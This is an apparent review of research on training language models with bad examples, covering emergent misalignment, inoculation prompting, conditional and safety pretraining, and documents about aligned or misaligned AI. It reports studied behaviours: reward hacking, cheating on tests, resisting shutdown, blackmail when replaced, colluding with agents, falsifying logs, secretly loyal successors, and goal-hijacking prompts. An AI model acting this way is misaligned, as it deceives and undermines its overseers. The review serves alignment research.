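The paper's headline result is that the best CLAIR checkpoint gained 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. A developer should expect a smaller gain, because that checkpoint was chosen as the best of 18 on the same test. On the August version of the test, which used different questions, CLAIR with APO-zero was again the best combination, gaining 5.95 points at best and 4.39 on average. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, judged pairs of Llama's own answers did better than CLAIR.

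The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the type of contrast matters. Its chosen responses also came from GPT-4-turbo, but they were written from scratch. SFT on these responses raised the June score slightly on average, so they were good enough to imitate. But every contrastive loss, which trains the model on how they differ from Llama's responses, lowered the score at every checkpoint.

CLAIR's advantage also depended on the loss. With DPO, training on CLAIR pairs lowered the average June score, and the August score was about the same as with judged pairs of Llama's own answers. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, because a revision and its original are so similar. APO-zero works against this by continuing to raise the revision's likelihood.

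The results mostly followed the expected rule for choosing between the APO losses. APO-down was better for the answers by other models, about 80% of which came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. APO-zero was much better for CLAIR's revisions. In the judged pairs of Llama's own answers, the chosen responses are only slightly better than its usual ones. For these pairs, APO-zero produced the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the better average.

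This rule also helps explain when delta learning works. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO behaves like APO-zero early in training and more like APO-down later. When both responses are weak, lowering both of their probabilities later in training may help, because it leaves more probability for the model's own better answers. But when Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen's 72B model with responses from its 32B or 14B models, both responses were much better than those of the model being trained. Both became less likely during DPO, and the model ended up worse than before.

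A base model seldom writes a careful, honest reply unprompted, so APO-zero should suit most pairs of good and deliberately bad replies at that stage. Later in training, the chosen replies may be better than the model's own for some prompts and worse for others. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the loss separately for each pair, using an existing reward model to score the replies. This would again require a reward model, which is often trained on human preference data.

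## Imitating misaligned text with and without a marker

A developer can also train a model to imitate the bad reply, either alone or with a marker or explanation that identifies it as bad. Without a marker, training on a narrow set of bad replies can change the model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models also became more likely to promote anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task instead of doing it properly. They also produced it with harmless data, by training a model to express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune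 recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not produce it. Removing harmful text from the fine-tuning data would therefore not always prevent emergent misalignment.

In one of Betley and colleagues' controls, the code was just as insecure, but the user gave an educational reason for wanting it. This prevented most of the broad misbehaviour. The models learned to write the same kind of code in both cases, so the context around an example must affect what a model learns from it.

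Affected models misbehave only some of the time. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), for example, models gave misaligned answers in 11% of cases after being fine-tuned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. If the data contain hundreds of replies like the one about phoning in sick, a model could fit them by learning a narrow rule about presentations or by imitating someone who gives bad advice in general. The second may be easier to learn because the base model can already write such characters.

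*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found evidence for this in GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. The feature that most effectively pushed the model towards misalignment was most active on pretraining documents that quoted morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that try to give the assistant a new personality.

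Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this work to four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering features in misaligned models brought their rates back almost to normal. When they searched one million web documents for text connected with these features, they mostly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

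The steering experiments show that these features can cause misbehaviour. The document search is weaker evidence that villain stories created the features, because it only shows which text they match. Removing the stories and pretraining again would be a more direct test. But the tendency to misbehave seems to exist before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those prompts afterwards.

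### Learning to criticise the bad answer

Mistake analysis avoids imitation by moving the bad answer from the model's reply into the prompt. The model then learns to write a critique of that answer. *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training.

The developer first asks the model to answer requests in a harmful, unethical and offensive way. Repeating this instruction in three places raised the share of harmful answers from 47.2% to 72.2%. The same model then receives each request and its bad answer, with a hint that the answer may be harmful, and writes a critique explaining why. For fine-tuning, the developer removes the hint, so the model has to produce the critique from the request and answer alone. The training data also include 52,000 ordinary helpful examples and safe answers to 10,260 harmful requests. Once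 the fine-tuned model is in use, every request comes with a reminder to be harmless, ethical and inoffensive.

Chen and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain why learning to judge answers might improve the answers themselves:

P(answer | request, harmless) = P(harmless | request, answer) · P(answer | request) / P(harmless | request)

Suppose the practice-run reply and the sick-call reply are equally likely. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being harmless, asking for a harmless reply should produce the practice run 60% of the time. If training changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the figure should rise to 95%. The formula assumes that the model's harmlessness estimates and its replies come from one consistent probability distribution. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the argument needs experimental support.

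GPT-4 scored the results, with checks by human annotators. The harmless rate is based on 1,523 harmful requests, and the helpfulness score, out of ten, is based on 805 ordinary ones.

| Training of Alpaca-7B | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 6.21 |
| SFT on safe and helpful answers | 63.0 | 6.27 |
| RLHF | 64.1 | 6.30 |
| Mistake analysis, critiques written without the hint | 63.3 | 6.30 |
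| Mistake analysis, critiques written with the hint | 72.4 | 6.38 |
| Mistake analysis, critiques by GPT-3.5 | 74.1 | 6.31 |

Critiques written without the hint added almost nothing to SFT, so the quality of the explanation matters, and adding bad answers to the prompts is not enough. The reminder probably didn't cause the whole gain, since both versions presumably received it. When Chen and colleagues added critiques of a second bad answer to each request, the harmless rate fell slightly, to 71.2%.

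The method also helped ChatGLM-6B, which already had safety training, resist "goal hijacking", in which an attacker tells the model to ignore its original request and do something harmful instead. The harmless rate on these attacks was 68.4% before training, 77.2% after SFT and 85.3% after mistake analysis. There were only 136 attack prompts, so the lead over SFT is about 11 prompts. Helpfulness fell from 8.32 to 8.26 after mistake analysis and to 8.16 after SFT.

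Chen and colleagues say the method needs no additional human annotation. This is true of the critiques, but the safe answers for Alpaca came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where people had labeled which response was more harmful. The evaluation also includes no benchmarks with correct answers, so it doesn't measure task accuracy.

### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues' method, inoculation prompting, still trains the model to imitate the bad reply but adds a system prompt instructing the model to behave badly. The training example might begin with "You give dishonest advice", followed by the nervous speaker's message and the reply about phoning in sick. The developer leaves that prompt out when the model is in use.

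They first tried inoculation with two harmless traits. GPT-4.1 was trained on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and capital letters, and then used both on unrelated prompts. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated prompts in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals had the opposite effect. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less often, but this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

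The same approach worked against emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. The models still showed each narrow behaviour without the prompt, and their scores on general benchmarks were not significantly worse than those of models trained without inoculation.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to data that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. To stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they changed the training prompts to request code that works on the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. Across four settings, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the useful skill.

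Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the bad reply less surprising. SFT pushes up the score of the next token in the training reply with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the first word of the sick-call advice has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.60 after "You give dishonest advice". The prompt then lowers the initial push from 0.98 to 0.40 and the possible gain in log-probability from 3.9 to 0.5. This reduces the pressure to change parameters that also affect replies to ordinary prompts.

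Several results fit this account. Wichers and colleagues found that the most effective inoculation prompts were those that most strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training, so developers can compare prompts without training on each one. Tan and colleagues also tried a meaningless string and a prompt that mentioned writing code but not its flaws. Neither prevented emergent misalignment, though both should have if any distinctive context could confine the bad behaviour.

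The prompt also needs to describe the behaviour accurately. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure code examples with a trigger string and 6,000 secure ones without it, and the model misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt did little to prevent this. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token worked well, even without specifying the token.

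### How the bad behaviour comes back

Inoculation changes when the bad behaviour appears but does not remove it. Tan and colleagues still brought out broad misalignment in the insecure-code models with a short system prompt about code, which their paper gives as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. Models trained on insecure code with an educational reason followed a similar pattern, so Betley and colleagues' control probably works as a kind of inoculation too.

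*Conditional misalignment* reports that one inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6% in models trained on Hitler-like answers. Another, which asked for the kind of response a well-known 20th-century person might have given, reduced them to 2%. But the model trained with the second prompt gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with some test prompts, and it identified itself as Hitler 90% of the time when the researchers restored its inoculation prompt. The model trained with the first prompt became significantly more misaligned when a system prompt told it to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character, which a developer could easily do in a real product.

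*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is most likely to restore the behaviour if it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This could help a developer choose which prompts to test before releasing a model.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to midtraining and put a special quarantine token in the prompts. Such a token seems safer than ordinary words because users are unlikely to type it, but every cue tested afterwards raised misalignment. Negating the inoculation prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour, as did replacing the token with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

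*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and tests a possible fix. After inoculation, further training with the prompt present teaches the model to give the reply it would have given without the prompt. Unless such a fix proves reliable, a low misalignment rate under the default prompt is weak evidence that an inoculated model is safe.

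### Marking text during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes conditional training, which uses a marker from the start of pretraining. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code. Each segment that scores above a threshold gets a "good" token before it, and the rest get a "bad" token. The model learns to predict the whole sequence with the usual loss. To generate text, the developer prompts the model with the "good" token.

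Suppose 5% of the segments in the training text are bad. A model that perfectly imitates the unmarked text will write bad segments 5% of the time. If a scorer catches 90% of the bad segments and never marks a good segment as bad, only about 0.5% of the segments marked "good" are bad. A model that perfectly imitates the marked text would write bad segments at that lower rate when sampled with the "good" token. We could not expect it to do better, because the bad segments the scorer missed are also marked "good".

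Korbak and colleagues tested this on 124-million-parameter models with 3.32 billion tokens of training text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training also gave slightly higher accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and similar scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. But in a separate experiment that rewarded compliance with a Python style guide, the resulting models did worse than ordinary ones on HumanEval, which tests whether code works.

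Filtering out bad documents was the next best method for alignment, but it reduced general capabilities on the private information and style guide tasks. Unlikelihood training did well on toxicity but only slightly improved alignment on the other two tasks.

In the same study, Korbak and colleagues tested whether the marker could be introduced later. They took models that had seen half or nine-tenths of the data without markers and used the rest for training with feedback. Neither approach matched conditional training from the start. On avoiding leaks of private information, where a lower score is better, models scored 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. An adversary also needed ten rounds of attack prompts to make the model trained with markers throughout leak as much as a fine-tuned one did after one round.

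These results come from models that were tiny by current standards. The same scorers marked the training text and evaluated the output, so the evaluation could not detect bad text that the scorers missed. Conditional training can happen before anyone compares a model's answers, but it still relies on some human judgments, because the toxicity scorer learned from comments that people had rated.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful web text

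In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a larger set of changes on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (least safe). A language model then rewrote unsafe passages to explain their risks or history. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and many of these also became educational articles about why the request was wrong.

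They also inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe text, so that it made up about 5% of the sequence. Unlike Korbak's "good" token, this tag lets the developer use the model's knowledge of harmful text to detect harmful output as the model writes. A search method called SafeBeam extends several possible continuations at once and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then continues with the most probable of the rest.

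The main test measured how often harmful requests succeeded after instruction tuning with safety examples and then fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems. The mathematics data contained nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on such data can weaken earlier safety training. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
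| Only text with the best safety score | 43.8 |
| With rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6 |
| With refusals added | 25.1 |
| With moral education added | 20.0 |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8 |

Training on only the safest text was worse than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model not having seen unsafe patterns. Adding rewritten text to the safest text lowered attack success from 43.8% to 33.6%, and also adding refusals and moral education lowered it to 20.0%. The last row probably includes the effect of SafeBeam as well as the tags. When Maini and colleagues added tags only during instruction tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%.

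Attack success was low for every model immediately after instruction tuning, so a developer who tested only then would have seen little benefit from safety pretraining. The benefit survived further training, which is one goal of front-loading. But some of the benefit may come from the model that rewrote the text, Llama 3.1 8B, whose instruction-tuned version had already been aligned using human preferences.

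Maini and colleagues report that their models were about as accurate as models trained on raw web data across nine standard benchmarks. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures for the same kind of model in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training on safe text alone, or never adding them. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, respectively, so starting early did not reduce accuracy. The clearest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model scored 12.7% with the interventions from the start and 6.0% with safe text alone. The rewritten text probably preserved facts that filtering removed.

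The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models, and 20% gave the best results after mathematics training. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning was best in both cases. The detector may be more reliable when the model has associated the tag with harmful text for longer. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that early tagging made harmful and safe text easier to separate in the model's activations.

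Models that started training on rewritten text later also saw less of it, so the study did not vary timing alone. But safety did not steadily improve with more of this text, so quantity cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Toxic text without a marker

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to pretraining data without marking or rewriting it. They trained models with the Olmo-1B architecture on a fixed amount of cleaned web text (about 20 billion tokens) plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

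The table compares pretraining on clean data with pretraining on a mixture containing 10% toxic text. Toxicity scores come from ToxiGen prompts and run from 0 to 100. The loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Later correction | Toxicity, clean pretraining | Toxicity, 10% toxic text | Loss, clean pretraining | Loss, 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
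| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Steering here means shifting the activations of the 30 attention heads that best detect toxicity away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The model with toxic pretraining had a lower toxicity score under weak steering than the clean model had under strong steering, and weak steering harmed its predictions much less. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23, which means that the model gave the actual next token only about half as much probability on average as before.

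The proposed reason is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share directions. Li and colleagues measure how much one feature shares with another as

entanglement of feature i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8 with informal speech, moving one unit away from toxicity would also move the model 0.8 units along the direction for informal speech. With an entanglement of 0.4, the side effect would be half as large. Rare features are more likely to have poor directions because training has little reason to separate them from common ones.

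Li and colleagues showed this in a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions. The most evenly spread arrangement would still leave a maximum entanglement of at least 0.43, and the features settled at about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data started higher and fell towards that level as their data increased.

The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better in the activations of the model trained with 25% toxic text, by about one percentage point on average. That model also had more attention heads that were especially good detectors, and steering uses only the best heads. These results fit the explanation but don't show that lower entanglement caused the improvement.

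Training on toxic text did not obviously harm general ability. Models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data scored higher on MMLU, but they also trained on more text in total, which may have helped. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan data made up about 10% of the training text, and it rose again with larger amounts. Li and colleagues warn that other developers would need to find the best amount for their own models.

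DPO reduced toxicity much further in the model pretrained on toxic text than in the other model, although both trained on the same preference data. Bad pretraining text might therefore make a given set of preference pairs more effective. It would not replace those pairs, because the base model pretrained on toxic text was more toxic until something corrected it.

### Why the stage might matter

Unmarked bad text in pretraining did harm Li and colleagues' models. Before any correction, the 10% mixture raised toxicity by 8 points on ToxiGen and by 15 points on RealToxicityPrompts, a similar test. It is unclear why this damage was easier to correct than the damage in models with emergent misalignment.

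Much of the answer may be that Li and colleagues corrected their models, while most tests of emergent misalignment use uncorrected ones. The type of correction also seems to matter. In their experiments, toxic pretraining helped DPO and steering a lot but helped SFT on ordinary instruction data very little. Similarly, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that, after further fine-tuning on harmless data, an emergently misaligned model can pass standard tests but still misbehave on certain prompts. Good examples alone may not teach a model enough about what to avoid. A useful next test would be to train an emergently misaligned model with DPO and then look for prompts that restore its bad behaviour.

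Even in Li and colleagues' models, the correction may be less complete than it appears from the toxicity scores. When they used an automated method to find adversarial prompts, attacks on the uncorrected models succeeded 80% of the time after clean pretraining and 82% after toxic pretraining. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference of 15 prompts out of 200 between the steered models could be due to chance.

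Dilution is another possible explanation. The 4chan posts made up at most a quarter of the pretraining data, whereas a narrow fine-tuning dataset may contain only misaligned examples. Mixing harmless examples into such a dataset reduces emergent misalignment on standard tests, and in Li and colleagues' study, larger shares of toxic text eventually made steering less effective. But according to the review of earlier evidence in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, diluted fine-tuning data can still leave misalignment that appears under particular prompts, so dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

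The training stage probably matters too. Pretraining text comes from many writers, and the model has to learn to tell them apart, so a 4chan post teaches it about one kind of writer. In a typical fine-tuning example, the bad text is the assistant's own reply, so the easiest way to fit the data may be to change the assistant's character. This fits the evidence that persona features form in pretraining and become stronger during fine-tuning. During pretraining there is much less of an assistant character to damage, although synthetic documents about AI behaviour, such as those in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), can start to shape one.

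Other pretraining results suggest that exposure to bad text can help. In Maini and colleagues' study, a model trained on raw web text was less vulnerable than one trained on only the safest text, and tags introduced in pretraining lasted better than those introduced in fine-tuning. But an early marker isn't always enough, since misalignment still returned after inoculation in midtraining.

None of these studies uses the same misaligned text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A direct test would use the same share of misaligned text at each stage, present it both as forum posts and as assistant replies, and then correct every model in the same way. Until someone runs this test, the safest reading is that unmarked misaligned text may be useful in pretraining when a contrastive correction follows, but is a poor choice for the last stage of training.

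## Documents about aligned and misaligned AI before post-training

Pretraining data contain descriptions of how AI systems behave, for instance in novels about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive language models. These descriptions may affect what kind of assistant a model becomes when a developer later trains it to answer as one. To test this, researchers have added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly to the training data used before post-training.

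### How a description could turn into behaviour

If a prompt begins with "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a chance to avoid shutdown, a base model's continuation depends on what AIs did in similar passages of its training data. If those AIs usually resisted shutdown, the model will tend to predict resistance. When the model is used as an assistant, it acts by generating the text it predicts. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

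For this to happen, the model has to apply statements about AI in general to the assistant it plays. For example, a thousand news stories might describe an AI that tells nervous speakers to phone in sick. The stories contain no conversations to imitate, so the model could only pick up the habit indirectly. Research on "out-of-context learning" suggests that models can absorb statements in training and act on them in other situations.

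In the simplest version of the hypothesis, the model copies the frequencies in its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 passages about an AI that could resist shutdown, and it resists in 45 of them. The model would choose resistance 45% of the time. Adding 400 passages in which the AI accepts shutdown would lower this to 9%, and adding 400 in which it resists would raise it to 89%. The main experiment on this question found roughly the predicted drop but not the predicted rise.

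### Tice and colleagues' experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline received ordinary text. For another model, they removed most text about AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more models received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed an AI taking the aligned action for one model and the misaligned action for the other.

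The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action would always tempt an AI with almost any goal, for example because it brings resources or prevents shutdown.

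Tice and colleagues generated matching documents for 2,671 of these questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

Many of the aligned documents contain a contrast, because they describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and explain why the AI rejects it. But no model was trained on both aligned and misaligned documents, so the training was not contrastive in the strict sense.

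The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. "Late" means the documents appeared only in midtraining, and "last" means they appeared only in an extra billion training tokens after midtraining. Both used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount used throughout training. The post-trained models had a system prompt calling them helpful, honest and harmless.

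| Documents added | Base model, matching questions | Base model, other questions | Post-trained, matching questions | Post-trained, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| None, and AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned, late | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned, last | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
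| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned, late | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned, last | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Adding aligned documents throughout training cut the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. These questions share the format and general subject of the rest, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation. Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI.

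The baseline's 45% is harder to interpret. Each question has two options, shown in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The baseline also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, so some of its misaligned choices may be closer to guessing than to a learned expectation that AIs behave badly. The 51% after training on misaligned documents is also hard to distinguish from guessing. The 74% in the last row is well above 50%, so it is much better evidence that descriptions of bad AI can make a model's choices worse.

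### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs made with delta learning. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout. Fine-tuning on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the rates.

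The benefit survives later training, which is one of the two ways a method can count as front-loading. However, the safety data in that post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the synthetic documents were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training that targeted deception directly might have closed more of the gap. OLMo 2 7B, a more capable open model that had not seen the synthetic documents, scored 7.7% with the same prompt, so a rate of 9% is also possible without them.

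Late insertion is cheaper because a developer can apply it to an existing base model. It affected the base models more than insertion throughout did, but for aligned documents this advantage disappeared after post-training. Adding them at the very end then worked as well as adding them throughout when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and nearly as well without that prompt (15.2% against 13.2%).

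More strangely, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout training ended with a misalignment rate of 21%, well below the baseline's 34%, while the two that saw them only near the end finished above the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as in Li and colleagues' work on toxic text. But the first model's rate had already dropped substantially early in midtraining, before any correction and while the share of misaligned documents was unchanged. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that drop.

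### Fiction and emergent misalignment

The benefit may be narrow. Tice and colleagues tried adding stories about virtuous AIs in midtraining, including versions of public-domain novels in which a character such as Huckleberry Finn has a loyal AI companion. These stories did far less than the targeted documents, even though the rewritten novels came to about 880 million tokens. Many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, which may partly explain the gap, but Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked better mainly because they resemble the test.

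They also checked whether aligned documents protect against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned their four main models on small sets of answers that gave bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports, then asked open-ended questions on other subjects. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others, so the aligned documents gave no consistent protection. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on aligned documents and then on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

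### The cost in task accuracy

Tice and colleagues also tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), IFEval (following instructions), PopQA (factual recall) and CUTE (spelling and character-level tasks).

| Documents added | ARC Easy | PIQA | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
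| None | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| None, and AI text removed | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Aligned, throughout | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Aligned, late | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Aligned, last | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Aligned, throughout, and AI text removed | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
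| Misaligned, throughout | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Tice and colleagues call this a "minimal safety tax", which fairly describes a four-point fall in the average but not the 11-point falls on ARC Easy and PIQA. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores about 0.50, and a fall from 0.66 to 0.55 removes about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. Inserting the documents late avoided most of the loss on ARC Easy but lowered the MMLU score by six points.

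It is also unclear how much of these losses the documents caused. When Tice and colleagues added the same documents to the filtered text, ARC Easy and PIQA hardly changed, but GSM8K fell to 0.24. The losses shift between benchmarks, so they seem to be partly random variation between training runs. The order of the training data also differed between models. Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat any with a different random seed.

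All the models trained with aligned documents averaged below the baseline, so the documents probably lower performance somewhat. Without repeated runs, though, the table can't show whether the drop is large or minimal. A developer who wanted the alignment benefit would do better to start with late insertion, which kept most of the benefit and reduced average performance less.

### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

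In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training so it would not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

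On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on documents about aligned AI was the most aligned and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI was the least, with the third model in between, as expected. All three models were much more aligned than those in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on questions without matching documents.

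OpenAI then used tests that look less like the documents. Seven were chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and blackmail when the model faces replacement. The model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without extra documents on every chat test.

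The agent tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The ranking of the models changed from test to test. The model trained on aligned documents did best at avoiding collusion with other agents and falsification of logs, but worst on a task about verifying long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly. They also performed similarly on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and CodeForces (competitive programming), so the documents did not visibly reduce accuracy on these benchmarks.

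### The salience hypothesis

OpenAI suggests that misaligned documents sometimes help because they make alignment failures more salient to the model. Both the aligned and the misaligned documents show AIs with opportunities to misbehave. A model that already recognises such situations might need fewer reinforcement learning examples to learn good behaviour. If so, the subject of the documents would matter more than the action the AI takes. OpenAI compares this with earlier findings that bad text can be useful, especially with a marker or an inoculation prompt.

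The hypothesis fits the chat results, where either kind of document was at least as good as none. It also fits Tice and colleagues' model that saw misaligned documents throughout and still ended up more aligned than the baseline. It is harder to reconcile with their models that saw misaligned documents only near the end, which finished worse than the baseline. OpenAI also inserted its documents late.

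The hypothesis also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would teach good behaviour. It apparently did, since scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this training. OpenAI could test the idea further by midtraining a fourth model on 340 million tokens of neutral text about AI. If that model improved as much, the topic alone would be enough to produce the gain. The comparison model had no extra midtraining, so even text unrelated to AI might have produced it.

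The documents might also make a model better at recognising tests. Both sets describe researchers examining an AI's behaviour, and a model that notices it is being examined might behave well only for that reason. OpenAI lists this possibility as something to check.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found the expected order on the questions they share. OpenAI's negative results come from kinds of tests that Tice and colleagues mostly did not run. The closest test in the earlier study, an emergent misalignment experiment with open-ended answers, was also negative. The simplest explanation is that the documents teach a model what an AI should do in the situations they describe, and that this carries over poorly to ordinary conversations and agent tasks.

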